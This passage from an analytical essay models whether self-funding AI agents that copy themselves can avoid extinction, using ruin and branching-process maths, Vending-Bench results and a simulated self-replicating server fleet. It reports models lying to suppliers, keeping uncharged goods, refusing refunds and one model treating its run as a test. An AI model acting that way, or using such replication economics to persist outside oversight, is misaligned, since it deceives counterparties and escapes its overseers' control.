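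Saving the cheap level for emergencies is also odd, because an agent should always use that level if it produces a larger surplus, and switching to it usually makes recovery harder if it produces a smaller one. The cheap level makes the most sense during a temporary lack of work, when the agent can cut its costs without giving up any income. A low balance is an unreliable sign of a lack of work, since an agent can be short of money while customers are waiting.

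### Vending-Bench, a test with a daily fee and bankruptcy

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether a model can keep a small business solvent. Each model received $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The model had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and restock the machine. Sales depended on price, product range, weekday, season and weather. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. With no sales and no purchases, $500 would cover the fee for 250 days.

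Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, counting unsold stock, but its worst run sold nothing and ended with $476. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572, a small profit on $500, because one good run lifted the average. Its other four runs failed within days without a single sale.

Many of these failures don't resemble a random walk. In Sonnet's shortest run, the model tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When it continued to be charged the $2 fee, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. It still had about 95% of its money. An agent that stops trading while solvent turns its surplus into a steady loss and will eventually run out of money. On average, every model Backlund and Petersson tested stopped making sales before its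 run ended. A ruin probability based on an agent's good months would have been far too low for any of them.

They also varied the starting money and the daily fee for one model, GPT-4o mini. Starting with $100 instead of $500 cut sales sharply. Starting with $2,500 raised them slightly, but the runs varied too much to be sure of the increase. With a fee of $5 a day, no run reached day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the model tended to fall into a loop of waiting for the next day. A larger reserve protects an agent against bad luck, but it would not prevent this kind of inactivity.

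Later models do far better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but runs for a simulated year and scores the final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November 2026 with $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. It had identified the run as a test, treated suppliers and customers as possible traps, and placed orders too small for wholesale discounts. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of its poor result.

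GPT-6 Astra's balance grew by about $41 a day, more than 20 times the daily fee. Andon Labs lists its average final balance over five runs as $15,515 ± $1,074. If the $1,074 is the standard deviation between runs, daily income varied by roughly $56 and the formula gives almost no chance of running out of money. If it is the standard error of the average, daily income varied by about $126 and the chance is about 7%. Both estimates treat the average surplus as constant, but a new business earns least in its first weeks, when its reserve is also smallest.

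The fee does not include the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts that cost at $810 for a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Sol's final balance averaged $14,428. If each agent paid for its own model, Astra's fixed costs would more than double, its starting runway would fall from 250 days to about 118, and its lead over Sol would shrink from $1,087 to $381. Neither agent's margin would be close to thin. The weaker Grok 4.3 made a clear loss, ending the year with an average of $35 of its original $500.

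Some of the profit came from conduct that would be risky outside a simulation. Andon Labs found that all three models in its September trial lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it was never charged for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. Real suppliers and payment companies could close an agent's accounts over such conduct, so it may increase both the agent's surplus and how often it loses accounts.

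Real customers have been much harder to win than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' December trial with real money, the five businesses that Claude Fable 5.2 ran lost an average of about $63 a day each, before model costs. At that rate, each business would use up its $1,000 in about 16 days, and any larger reserve would only have delayed bankruptcy.

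## Calculating whether a lineage of copies dies out

Even a profitable agent eventually loses its account and stops running, so a population can last only if it replaces the agents it loses. Even when births outpace deaths on average, a lineage can die out early through bad luck. The theory of branching processes gives the probability of this by modeling populations whose members each leave a random number of successors, independently of one another.

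### Surnames and the extinction equation

The theory grew out of a question from Francis Galton, who studied heredity and wanted to know how many of a nation's surnames would disappear by chance. *Extinction of Families*, which he wrote with the mathematician Henry Watson in 1874, assumes that a share a₀ of men have no sons who reach adulthood, a share a₁ have one, a share a₂ have two, and so on. A surname lasts as long as somebody bears it, just as a lineage lasts as long as any of its agents is running.

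Let x be the chance that the line descending from one man eventually ends. If he has k sons, his line ends only if all k of their lines end, which has probability x^k. Averaging over the possible numbers of sons gives

x = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + …

The shares add up to 1, so x = 1 always solves this equation, and Watson and Galton concluded that all surnames tend to disappear. But if men have more than one son on average, the equation also has a smaller solution, which is the correct chance that the name dies out. Substituting x = 0 into the right-hand side gives a₀, the chance that the name has gone after one generation. Substituting a₀ gives the chance that it has gone after two, and so on. These chances rise towards the smaller solution and never pass it.

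Watson and Galton's own example shows the mistake. They assumed a distribution of sons that averages 1.25 per man and calculated that, out of 1,000 names, 237 disappear in the first generation, another 109 in the second and only six in the tenth, by which time 533 have disappeared. If the calculation is continued, the total levels off at about 553, and the other 447 names last indefinitely.

If the average is one successor or fewer, the smallest solution is 1 and extinction is certain, unless every member always leaves exactly one successor. Watson and Galton also worked through a case in which men are equally likely to have zero, one or two sons. The expected population stays constant while the number of surnames falls towards zero, much as in the fair coin game.

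Agents do not reproduce in neat generations. In 1948 Kendall, in *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process*, solved a version in which births and deaths happen at any moment, at rates that may change over time, for instance with the seasons. The simplest case has a constant birth rate λ and death rate μ per member. The next event is then a birth with probability λ/(λ + μ), so

x = (μ + λx²)/(λ + μ)

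and the smaller solution is μ/λ when λ is larger than μ. If agents make copies at 0.30% a day and die at 0.24% a day, the population meets the copying condition comfortably, yet a lineage with one founder has an 80% chance of dying out.

### When births barely exceed deaths

For a near-critical population, one whose births barely exceed its deaths, there is a useful shortcut. Let M be the mean number of successors, V its variance, and y the chance that a lineage survives, so that x = 1 − y. When y is small, (1 − y)^k is close to 1 − ky + k(k − 1)y²/2. The average of k is M, and the average of k(k − 1) is close to V when M is close to 1. The extinction equation becomes

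1 − y ≈ 1 − My + Vy²/2

and therefore

y ≈ 2(M − 1)/V

Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, traces this approximation to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who used it to estimate how often a new, slightly advantageous mutation spreads. Such a mutation usually disappears, because a small advantage gives little protection while few individuals carry it.

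The variance matters as much as the excess of births. If each agent has a 55% chance of leaving two successors and otherwise leaves none, M is 1.1 and V is 0.99. The shortcut then gives a survival chance of 20%, and the exact answer is 18%. If instead one agent in ten leaves 11 successors and the other nine leave none, M is still 1.1, but V is 10.9 and the survival chance is 2%.

Some diseases spread this unevenly. *Population genetic models for the spatial spread of adaptive variants* cites estimates that as few as 2% to 10% of infected people may have caused up to 80% of SARS-CoV-2 transmission. A population of agents in which a few very successful businesses pay for nearly all the copies would be similarly likely to die out while small.

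The shortcut also assumes that each agent's luck is independent of the others'. Boenkost and Kersting (2021), in *Haldane's asymptotics for Supercritical Branching Processes in an iid Random Environment*, proved that when a whole generation shares good or bad luck, the survival chance can be lower, and can even be zero when M is slightly above 1.

### The invented agent with copies

Suppose the invented agent, which starts with a reserve F of $300, copies itself whenever its reserve reaches 2F, or $600, and gives the copy $300. Each then has the founder's starting reserve. The simplest way to count this is as two successors, the agent itself and its copy. An agent that goes broke before reaching $600 leaves none. The results below for this agent are original calculations from the formulas and do not appear in the named works.

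Let p be the chance that an agent reaches $600 before zero. It follows from the ruin probability, R = e^(−2mF/s²), which is 47%. A single agent that never copies can go broke in two ways. It can fall to zero without ever reaching $600, which has probability 1 − p. Or it can reach $600 and then lose $300 twice over, which has probability pR². So

R = (1 − p) + pR²

which gives

p = 1/(1 + R) = 1/(1 + e^(−2mF/s²))

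For the invented agent p is 68%.

A lineage dies out if its founder goes broke before copying, or if the founder copies itself and the lines of both successors end:

x = (1 − p) + px²

This is the equation that R satisfies, and its smaller solution is (1 − p)/p. The lineage therefore has the same 47% chance of dying out as a single agent has of going broke. Two agents with $300 each are as likely to both fail as one agent with $600 is to fail. In this model, without account loss, copying doesn't make it more likely that at least one agent survives.

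M is 2p, or 1.36, which is too far above 1 for Haldane's shortcut to work well. The shortcut gives a survival chance of 82% instead of the true 53%.

The average agent needs 600 days to save $300, but those that make a copy take only about 215 days on average. Agents that get lucky early copy themselves quickly, while many of the others go broke.

### Adding account loss to the lineage

When account loss is possible, an agent has to reach $600 before it goes broke or loses its account. If it gets there after t days, the chance that it still has its account is about e^(−dt). So p is the average of e^(−dt) over all histories, counting those in which the agent goes broke first as zero.

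Kuznetsov, Kyprianou and Rivero (2011), in *The theory of scale functions for spectrally negative Lévy processes*, review the general solution to this problem. It has the form p = W(F)/W(2F), where W is a "scale function" that depends on how the reserve moves. For a reserve that drifts and fluctuates in very small steps, Hubalek and Kyprianou (2008), in *Old and new examples of scale functions for spectrally negative Lévy processes*, give a formula for W. Apart from a constant factor, which cancels, it is

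W(u) = e^(−mu/s²) sinh(gu), where g = √(m² + 2ds²)/s²

(Their printed version omits the square on m.) Here sinh(z) is (e^z − e^(−z))/2, and cosh(z) is the same with a plus sign. Since sinh(2z) equals 2 sinh(z) cosh(z), the ratio simplifies to

p = e^(mF/s²)/(2 cosh(Fg))

Suppose d is 0.1% a day, so that an account lasts 1,000 days on average. For the invented agent, mF/s² is 0.375 and Fg is 0.769, so p is 1.455/2.620, or 56%. Of all agents, 26% go broke before copying and 18% lose their accounts before copying. The lineage's chance of dying out, (1 − p)/p, rises from 47% to 80%. The result is also 80% if the reserve moves by exactly $20 a day.

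An 18% chance of account loss lowers the chance of survival so much because survival depends on how far M exceeds 1. Account loss reduces M from 1.36 to 1.11, which removes more than two thirds of the excess. Haldane's shortcut is more accurate with M this close to 1, giving a survival chance of 22% against an exact 20%.

Most lineages that die out do so early. At this rate of account loss, 44% end with the founder and 55% have ended by the second generation. The remaining risk fades more slowly. Under Bürger's bound on how fast it fades, the share of lineages still running takes up to 19 generations of about six months each, or about nine years, to fall to 22%, a tenth above its final value.

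The chance that a lineage with one founder dies out depends on the margin and on d as follows:

| Margin | No account loss | d = 0.1% a day | d = 0.2% a day | d = 0.5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 47% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 22% | 46% | 72% | 100% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 35% | 89% |

At d = 0.2%, a 5% margin leaves each agent with 0.93 successors on average, so extinction is certain.

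### More than one founder

If several founders start independently, the population dies out only if every lineage does. With n founders the chance is x^n. For the invented agent with its 5% margin:

| Founders | No account loss | d = 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% |
| 2 | 22% | 64% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 11% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 1.2% |

To bring the chance of extinction below 5%, a population needs four founders without account loss and 14 with it. Extra founders don't lower the chance of extinction when x is 1. At d = 0.2% a day, a population of a thousand founders with 5% margins would still die out, though it would take longer than a smaller one.

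Somebody could also launch a new founder each time a lineage ends. If each lineage has a 20% chance of surviving, it would take five launches on average to get one that lasts. *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease* makes the same calculation for a new disease that enters a population repeatedly. It finds that when each introduction has a small chance of success, the number of failures before the first success is inherently unpredictable, because the standard deviation is about as large as the average. Here the average is four failures, with a standard deviation of 4.5. There is a 33% chance that the first five launches all fail, so five failures would not show that such agents are unable to sustain a population.

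### The break-even margin

A lineage has some chance of lasting only if p is above one half. Setting p equal to one half gives the break-even margin, below which extinction is certain. For the invented agent, this margin is about 3% when d is 0.1% a day and about 18% when d is 0.5% a day.

A simple rule comes close to these answers:

m = dF

A population of N agents earns a total surplus of Nm a day. Copying only moves money from one agent to another, and an agent that goes broke has no money left to take out of the population. The population therefore loses money only through account loss, which removes dN agents a day along with their reserves. If the average reserve is about F, the population loses about dNF a day, and it can hold its size only if the surplus replaces that amount. With d at 0.1% and F at $300, the required surplus is 30 cents per agent per day, a margin of 3%.

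The rule would be exact if F were replaced by the average reserve that agents hold. Reserves range between zero and $600, and with no surplus they would average $300. A surplus pushes the average up, so the rule is slightly too optimistic, and more so when account losses are frequent:

| Daily account loss, d | Margin by the rule | Exact break-even margin | Average reserve at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
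| 0.1% | 3% | 3.1% | $311 |
| 0.2% | 6% | 6.5% | $323 |
| 0.5% | 15% | 17.7% | $354 |
| 1.0% | 30% | 38.7% | $387 |

The rule does not include the variability of income. Halving the daily swings to $10 slightly raises the exact break-even margin, from 3.1% to 3.4% at d = 0.1%, because agents with steadier income hold larger reserves on average, so each account loss costs more. Steadier income still helps a population that is above break-even. At a 5% margin, it lowers the chance of extinction from 80% to 70% for a population that starts with one founder.

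Reversing the calculation gives the highest rate of account loss that a population can withstand at a known margin. For the 5% margin, this is 0.157% a day, which is also the expected population's growth rate without account loss. Each lost account removes a random branch, so the loss rate d is subtracted directly from the growth rate. Without account loss, the expected population doubles in about 440 days. At d = 0.1%, it grows by only 0.057% a day and takes more than three years to double.

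One agent's records are too noisy to show whether a thin margin is above break-even, so an observer applying the rule would do better to compare the combined surplus of many agents with the reserves they lose when they lose their accounts.

There is little evidence about the size of d. *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, a post by samiopenlife on an AI agent's blog, describes five sales channels that all failed within 40 days. At one, an access key stopped working, and at another, the platform suspended the account without giving a reason. The other three failed because of rate limits or a lack of work. Losing two of five accounts in 40 days is roughly 1% per account per day, and the table shows that an agent would need a margin of about 39% to withstand that rate. But this is one agent's experience, and the agent kept running afterwards on a budget of $30 a day. Losing a place to sell is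 less serious than losing the reserve, so 1% is probably too high an estimate of d.

### Independent agents, free copying and unlimited custom

These results assume that each agent has its own wallet and that agents succeed or fail independently. If one event can close many accounts at once, a lineage with ten founders may be little safer than a lineage with one. The results also assume that every new copy finds as much work as its parent did. That may be true for the first few agents in a large market, but it can't remain true indefinitely.

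The assumption that copying is free is doubtful even for the first copy. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026), for example, a parent must pay for the new server and the transaction fees and also give the copy a starting balance. Suppose each copy costs the invented agent $30 on top of the $300, so that it must reach $630 before copying. At d = 0.1%, the chance of extinction rises from 80% to 89% with one founder and from 11% to 30% with ten. If the cost is about $69 or more, extinction is certain.

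A slow start has much the same effect as a fee. A copy has its parent's code but may have none of the parent's reviews or regular customers, and each day without income costs it $10. If every copy needed an extra $70 to get through a first week without a sale, a lineage with a 5% margin would be just below break-even.

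## Judging how the rule for copying affects survival: a simulated fleet of servers

An agent pays for each copy out of its own reserve. If it copies itself early, its lineage grows quickly, but each member has little money to survive a bad month. If it copies itself late, it is safer from insolvency, but it may lose its account and all its savings before it has made a copy. So far the invented agent has copied itself on reaching $600 and given the copy $300. Changing this rule can change whether its population survives.

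### Copying early and copying late

Suppose somebody has $600 to start a population of the invented agent, with its 5% margin and an account loss rate of 0.1% a day. The money could fund one agent with $600, two with $300 each, or more agents with less each. Each agent copies itself when its reserve reaches twice the starting amount, F, and gives the copy half. The scale-function formula, p = W(F)/W(2F), gives the chance that the population dies out. In the last column, each copy also costs $30, so an agent must reach 2F + 30 before it copies itself.

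| Starting reserve, F | Founders that $600 pays for | Chance of extinction, free copies | Chance of extinction, $30 per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | 8 | 28% | 100% |
| $150 | 4 | 37% | 73% |
| $200 | 3 | 45% | 67% |
| $300 | 2 | 64% | 79% |
| $600 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

If copies are free, early copying is best because it limits how much money can be lost with a single account. Without account loss, the chance of extinction would be 22% in every row.

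The $30 fee makes very early copying fatal, because each copy starts with a reserve of $75 and the fee is 40% of that amount. The best of these five rules is now to copy at $430 and give the copy $200.

Late copying leads to extinction with or without the fee. If agents hold about $600 on average, account loss costs each about 60 cents a day, which is more than their average surplus of 50 cents. Even with free copies, extinction is certain once the starting reserve exceeds about $460.

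### De Finetti's dividend problem

In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied a similar choice for companies. A company that pays its surplus to shareholders has less left to absorb losses. In his model, a company that wants to maximise the expected total of its payments, counting later ones for less, does best by paying out any surplus above a fixed ceiling.

Schmidli (2007) shows in *Optimisation Problems in Non-Life Insurance* that this policy eventually ruins the company. Because the reserve can't rise above the ceiling, some run of losses can always exhaust it, and given unlimited time such a run will occur.

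Copying also limits an agent's reserve. Even without account loss, the invented agent is certain to go broke eventually if it copies itself every time it reaches $600. On average, it lasts 670 days and makes 2.1 copies. Its lineage can still survive because the money it gives its copies stays in the lineage, unlike a company's dividends, which leave the business.

A parent can keep its ruin from being certain by giving less to its copies. Gerber and Shiu, in *On Optimal Dividends*, show that a company has some chance of surviving indefinitely if it pays out more slowly than it earns. If the invented agent put 25 cents a day towards copies, and only while it held more than $600, its own chance of ruin would be 57%, compared with 47% if it made no copies. *Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models* (2020) mentions two other remedies, a ceiling that rises over time and injections of new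 capital. For an agent, new capital would count as outside support.

### Earlier programs that paid for their own copies

Programs designed to pay for their own copies predate today's AI agents. *PlebNet* (Heijligers, van den Berg and Hoppenbrouwer, 2017) described software that would sell a service and use the proceeds to rent more servers for itself.

Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024), in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, built small programs that sold images they generated. A program copied itself once it had earned enough, so programs whose images sold well could leave more copies. Each copy differed slightly from its parent in appearance and behaviour. The team ran the system on a test network in 2022 and counted 225 agents.

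These 225 agents are weak evidence about survival at thin margins. A program on Ethereum pays when it does something but pays nothing while idle, so running out of money leaves it dormant rather than removing it. It also can't act until an outside user triggers it. Because an agent has no daily bill, it risks little by copying itself early.

### The rules of EternalSeedBox

Johan Pouwelse, who mentored the PlebNet project, returned to the idea in 2026 with EternalSeedBox, a fleet of servers that share freely licensed videos. He and Dogariu call each server a node. The nodes follow fixed rules and are not language models, so the experiment tests a copying rule rather than an AI agent's ability to earn money.

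A node costs €98 per 30 days, or €3.27 a day. Every 12 hours it checks its funds. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its remaining money to the richest other node and lets its lease run out. If it has less than 30 days of rent paid in advance, it buys more. It then copies itself if its cash and prepaid rent would still last about 90 days afterwards. The copy receives 30 days of rent and 40% of the cash the parent has left after paying for it.

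Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real node software in a simulation of the server market and the payment network. A simulated day took about 22 seconds.

### A run without income

In one run, the first node received €10,000 and the fleet had no income after that. The fleet grew to 33 nodes within 25 days. The first death was on day 49 and the last on day 153.

If the first node had made no copies, €10,000 would have paid its rent for 3,061 days, or more than eight years. The 33 nodes spent the same amount on rent in five months, running for an average of 93 days each. Copying shortens a population's life when the copies bring in no income. The rule didn't prevent this because it depends only on how much money a node has, not on whether it is earning any.

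About half of the nodes lived for 88 to 92 days. Dogariu and Pouwelse explain this cluster with the copying rule. Let R be a parent's runway in days before it copies itself. The parent pays for 30 days of the copy's rent. It has already paid for about 30 days of its own, so its remaining cash is worth R − 60 days, and 40% of that goes to the copy. The parent is left with

R' = R − 30 − 0.4(R − 60) = 0.6R − 6

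R' has to be at least 90, so a node can copy itself only if R is at least 160. A node with exactly 160 days keeps 90 and gives its copy 70, and neither can copy again. A richer node keeps copying until it has less than 160 days left. With no income, it then survives until its money runs out.

The rule explains why parents kept at least about 90 days, but not why so many nodes lived for almost exactly 90. A parent could stop copying with anything from 90 to 160 days left. Applying the formula repeatedly to 3,061 days produces 28 nodes with between 74 and 159 days each, a much wider spread than the simulation showed. Lifespans in the simulation were close to 30, 60, 90, 120 or 150 days, all multiples of the 30-day rental period, so buying rent a month at a time probably helped create the cluster around 90 days.

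Such a cautious rule would work poorly for the invented agent. The agent would copy itself at $1,600, keep $900 and give the copy $700. With account loss at 0.1% a day, it would need a margin of about 10% to break even, compared with 3.1% under the $600 rule. Dogariu and Pouwelse did not simulate bans or thefts, so their results could not show this drawback of large reserves.

### A run with income

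The other run lasted 510 simulated days, until the computer running it crashed. Nodes received shares of a simulated income, and these shares varied randomly from node to node and day to day. There were 268 births and 190 deaths, and after the initial growth the fleet stayed between about 40 and 80 nodes.

The median lifespan was 60 days, counting nodes that were still running at the end. A few nodes lasted about 500 days. A node that received a lot of money early could make a copy, keep most of its cash and soon copy itself again. According to Dogariu and Pouwelse, a small number of these rich nodes did most of the copying and made up for the short lives of the rest. At thin margins, a small population would be more likely to die out because it depended on so few nodes to make copies.

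Margins in this run were wide. Dogariu and Pouwelse set the daily income at eight to ten times the fleet's rent because about half of the payments never arrived. Nodes therefore received an average of four to five times their rent while income was on, a margin of 300% to 400%.

Crowding could not limit the fleet either, because total income rose with the number of nodes. The computer could run only about 60 to 80 nodes, so the simulation stopped all income when the fleet reached 60 nodes and restored it when the fleet fell to 40. A pause could end only after enough nodes had died, so each one cut the fleet by roughly half. The pauses probably also caused many of the short lifespans.

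The range of 40 to 80 nodes is therefore not evidence of a natural equilibrium at thin margins. Dogariu and Pouwelse present the run as a test of whether the copying software works when income is plentiful. It is good evidence that the software does, since the fleet made more than 200 copies without human help.

### Did caution help nodes survive?

Nodes also differed in how early they copied themselves. Each had a "caution" value c, and a parent had to keep a runway of 60(1 + c) days after copying. The first node had a c of 0.5, which gives the 90 days used above. Each copy's c differed randomly from its parent's, with a slight pull back towards 0.5. The permitted values of c gave required runways of 81 to 114 days.

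Dogariu and Pouwelse compared the more cautious half of the nodes with the less cautious half, leaving out the first 200 days. While income was on, the less cautious nodes each made 0.0294 copies a day and the more cautious ones 0.0198, so copying early led to about 50% more births. The more cautious nodes also died at a higher rate, 0.0088 a day against 0.0066, although caution was supposed to help them survive the pauses in income. That difference in death rates could easily be chance, since it would be only about two standard errors even if all 190 deaths in the run had counted towards it.

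Dogariu and Pouwelse suggest that caution didn't help because the pauses were short compared with the periods of income, but their figures make this doubtful. At the reported birth rates, a fleet of 60 would make about 1.5 copies a day while income was on, but the whole run averaged about one every two days. Income was therefore probably off more than half the time.

Another possible reason is that caution affects only the timing of copying, so it can't protect a node that never has enough money to copy itself. Many of the nodes that died young probably never had enough.

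They also conclude that selection favoured low caution, but the make-up of the fleet doesn't clearly support this. They divided the nodes into three bands of caution. Between day 90 and day 450, the middle band fell from 43% of the fleet to 16%, leaving 40% in the least cautious band and 43% in the most cautious. If selection had simply favoured low caution, the most cautious band should have shrunk. Random mutation alone would have reduced the middle band to about a third of the fleet, as later generations spread out from the starting value. With only one run, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining change was due to selection rather than luck.

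A trait like this might not evolve among agents built on language models. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that copies its weights exactly passes on no variation for selection to act on. Copying rules could still vary if parents changed their copies' written instructions, or if people launched agents with different rules.

### A run that could reveal an equilibrium

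To look for a natural equilibrium, an experimenter would remove the income switch and fix the total amount that customers spend, so that each additional node reduces the others' income. With €206 a day to share, 60 nodes would have a margin of 5%, while 63 would only just cover their rent. The simulation would also need reliable payments, realistic copying costs and a stated rate of account loss.

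The experimenter would then start separate fleets of different sizes, for example 5, 30 and 100 nodes. If the surviving fleets all grew or shrank towards the same size, that size would be an equilibrium. If even the largest fleets kept shrinking until they died out, there would be no equilibrium under those conditions.

Each starting size would need many runs. If the true chance of survival were 20%, a hundred runs would measure it with a standard error of four percentage points. The runs would also have to be much longer than 510 days, because at thin margins a population may take years to double. At 22 seconds per simulated day, a hundred runs of 5,000 days would take one computer about four months. A program that tracked only each node's money would be far faster and would be enough to test the economics.

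An experimenter comparing copying rules should give each rule its own fleet. In a mixed fleet, nodes that copy themselves early could take customers from the others, so their rule could spread even if it made the whole population more likely to die out.

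## Allowing for losses that hit many agents at once

Extra agents offer little protection against a shared loss, which is an event that kills or impoverishes many agents at once. With account loss at 0.1% a day, ten founders with 5% margins have only an 11% chance of all failing, because each must fail independently. Adding a 10% chance that one event kills every agent raises the risk to about 20%. A hundred founders, who would otherwise be almost certain to leave a surviving lineage, still face a 10% risk.

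### Independent and shared losses

Suppose each agent has a 2.5% chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, a population of 1,000 loses 25 agents a month on average, and usually between 20 and 30. Now suppose that half of all agents fail in one month in twenty, and none fail in the other months. The average is still 25 a month, but each month's loss is either zero or 500. With a million agents, independent losses would be an even steadier share of the total, but a shared loss would still take half. In *Stochastic extinction*, Tremblay (2026) draws the same distinction for plants and animals: changes in the environment can threaten even large populations, while chance in individual births and deaths matters mostly in small ones.

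Many agents can fail at once if they run on the same company's model, collect income through the same payment service, or share a software fault. Rising costs and falling demand act more slowly, by making every agent poorer. A 10% rise in running costs would turn the hypothetical agent's daily surplus of 50 cents into a loss of 50 cents. If the higher costs lasted six months, an agent that started with $300 and made no copies would have a 37% chance of going broke in that time, compared with 18% without the increase.

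### Events that hit many agents in 2026

On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using flat-rate Claude plans to run OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into an agent. An estimated 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Their owners could keep using Claude by paying for usage, but some reported that this would cost 10 to 50 times as much. Probably far fewer than 135,000 copies were affected, because OpenClaw also works with other companies' models.

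A self-funding agent could not absorb a price rise of that size. If model calls made up half of the invented agent's $10 daily cost and became ten times as expensive, the agent would cost $55 a day to run. It would use up its $300 in about a week, and a 50% margin would hardly help.

Earlier in the year, a change on Anthropic's servers made OpenClaw and three other agent tools stop working at once, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). In June, Anthropic announced another change in how it would bill for agents, then suspended it two hours later.

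The largest example by number of agents is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz had found Moltbook's database publicly accessible, including the access keys of 1.5 million agents. Moltbook went offline for repairs and reset every agent's key, according to VKTR. One configuration mistake therefore interrupted access for every agent on the site. However, Wiz also found that the supposed agents were largely people running fleets of bots, and an agent loses little money when it loses access to a social network. If a payment service made the same mistake, agents could lose their reserves.

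Using several model providers does not rule out simultaneous failures. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, and their providers had identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The overlap may have been a coincidence. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) similarly thought that a run of outages affecting banks, airlines and email in November were probably unconnected, though the weaknesses behind them might be connected.

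These events show that one decision or mistake can reach a very large number of agents. They provide little evidence of how many agents such an event would shut down permanently, since none of the reports includes a count of permanent shutdowns, and owners generally paid to run the OpenClaw agents.

### Why long-run growth follows the average logarithm

Suppose a population grows by 3% every month but also has a one-in-twenty chance each month of losing half its members. These losses remove 2.5% a month on average, so the expected size grows by about 0.4% a month (1.03 × 0.975 ≈ 1.004).

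Yet the typical population shrinks. At 3% a month, it takes more than 23 months to recover from losing half its members, and such a loss occurs every 20 months on average. Starting with 100 agents:

| Time | Expected size | Size with the typical number of losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 129 | 74 |
| 10 years | 166 | 54 |
| 20 years | 277 | 29 |

As in the coin-tossing games, a few very lucky populations raise the average. After ten years, 56% of populations are smaller than when they started.

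Logarithms give the typical rate because growth multiplies. The size after many months is the starting size times the growth factor for each month, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Over a long period, the average of those logarithms settles at its expected value. As *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) explains, if A is the random growth factor, the population after t periods typically grows by about e^(t × E[ln A]) and not by E[A]^t. In the example,

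E[ln A] = ln 1.03 + 0.05 × ln 0.5 = 0.0296 − 0.0347 = −0.0051

so the typical population shrinks by about 0.5% a month.

When the shocks are small, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer:

long-run growth ≈ r − v/2

where r is the average growth rate and v is the variance of the shared shocks to growth. It follows from the approximation ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2. Only shocks that agents share belong in v. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) puts the luck of separate individuals in a different term, which becomes less important as the population grows. The invented agent's daily income swings of $20 therefore don't count towards v unless other agents have their good and bad days at the same time.

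The approximation is inaccurate for rare, large losses. In the example, where r is 0.00425 and v is 0.0126, it gives a decline of 0.2% a month instead of the true 0.5%. *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the formula requires shocks to be small or fairly symmetrical. An observer should use the exact logarithm for an event that might remove half the population.

A population's records, like a single agent's accounts, can also miss rare losses. The example population has a 54% chance of going a whole year without one. Tremblay points out that the measured variability of natural populations keeps rising as records get longer, because longer records contain more extreme events.

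Competition among agents would not save a population whose long-run growth rate, r − v/2, is negative. *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (2015) describes a model with both crowding and shared shocks, in which such a population is certain to decline towards zero. If the rate is positive, the population persists and its size fluctuates within a stable range.

Positive long-run growth does not guarantee survival either. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations of 100 individuals whose average number of offspring was 1.16 in about two thirds of generations and 0.76 in the rest. These figures imply expected growth of 2.8% a generation and typical growth of 0.9%. About a quarter of the populations died out within 100 generations. If each individual had gone through good and bad generations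 independently of the others, the chance that all 100 lineages ever die out would be about 0.5%, according to the extinction equation.

Okabe and colleagues also found that two populations with the same long-run growth can have different chances of surviving to a given date. Among populations shrinking at the same typical rate, those with larger swings were more likely to last, because a few had long runs of good luck. The average logarithm is a good test of whether a large population tends to grow, but a small population's chance of survival has to be calculated directly.

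Biological populations face the same problem. *Life‐history strategy and extinction risk in the warm desert perennial spring ephemeral* models a plant population that grows by about 9% a year on average but still has a 47% chance of falling below 200 plants within 50 years, because bad years hit all the plants together.

### The margin needed to offset shared losses

The example population must double in 20 months to hold its typical size, which takes growth of 3.5% a month instead of 3%. Copies of the invented agent start with $300 and lose accounts at 0.1% a day. For them, 3% monthly growth corresponds to a profit margin of about 6.4%, and 3.5% to about 7.0%.

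Without shared losses, the hypothetical agent's break-even margin is 3.1%. If the same average number of extra agents failed independently, it would be 5.9%. Failing together adds about 1.1 percentage points, which brings the required margin to about 7%. With a 5% margin, the population would shrink whether the extra agents failed independently or together.

### Lo and Zhao's model of lineages that fail together

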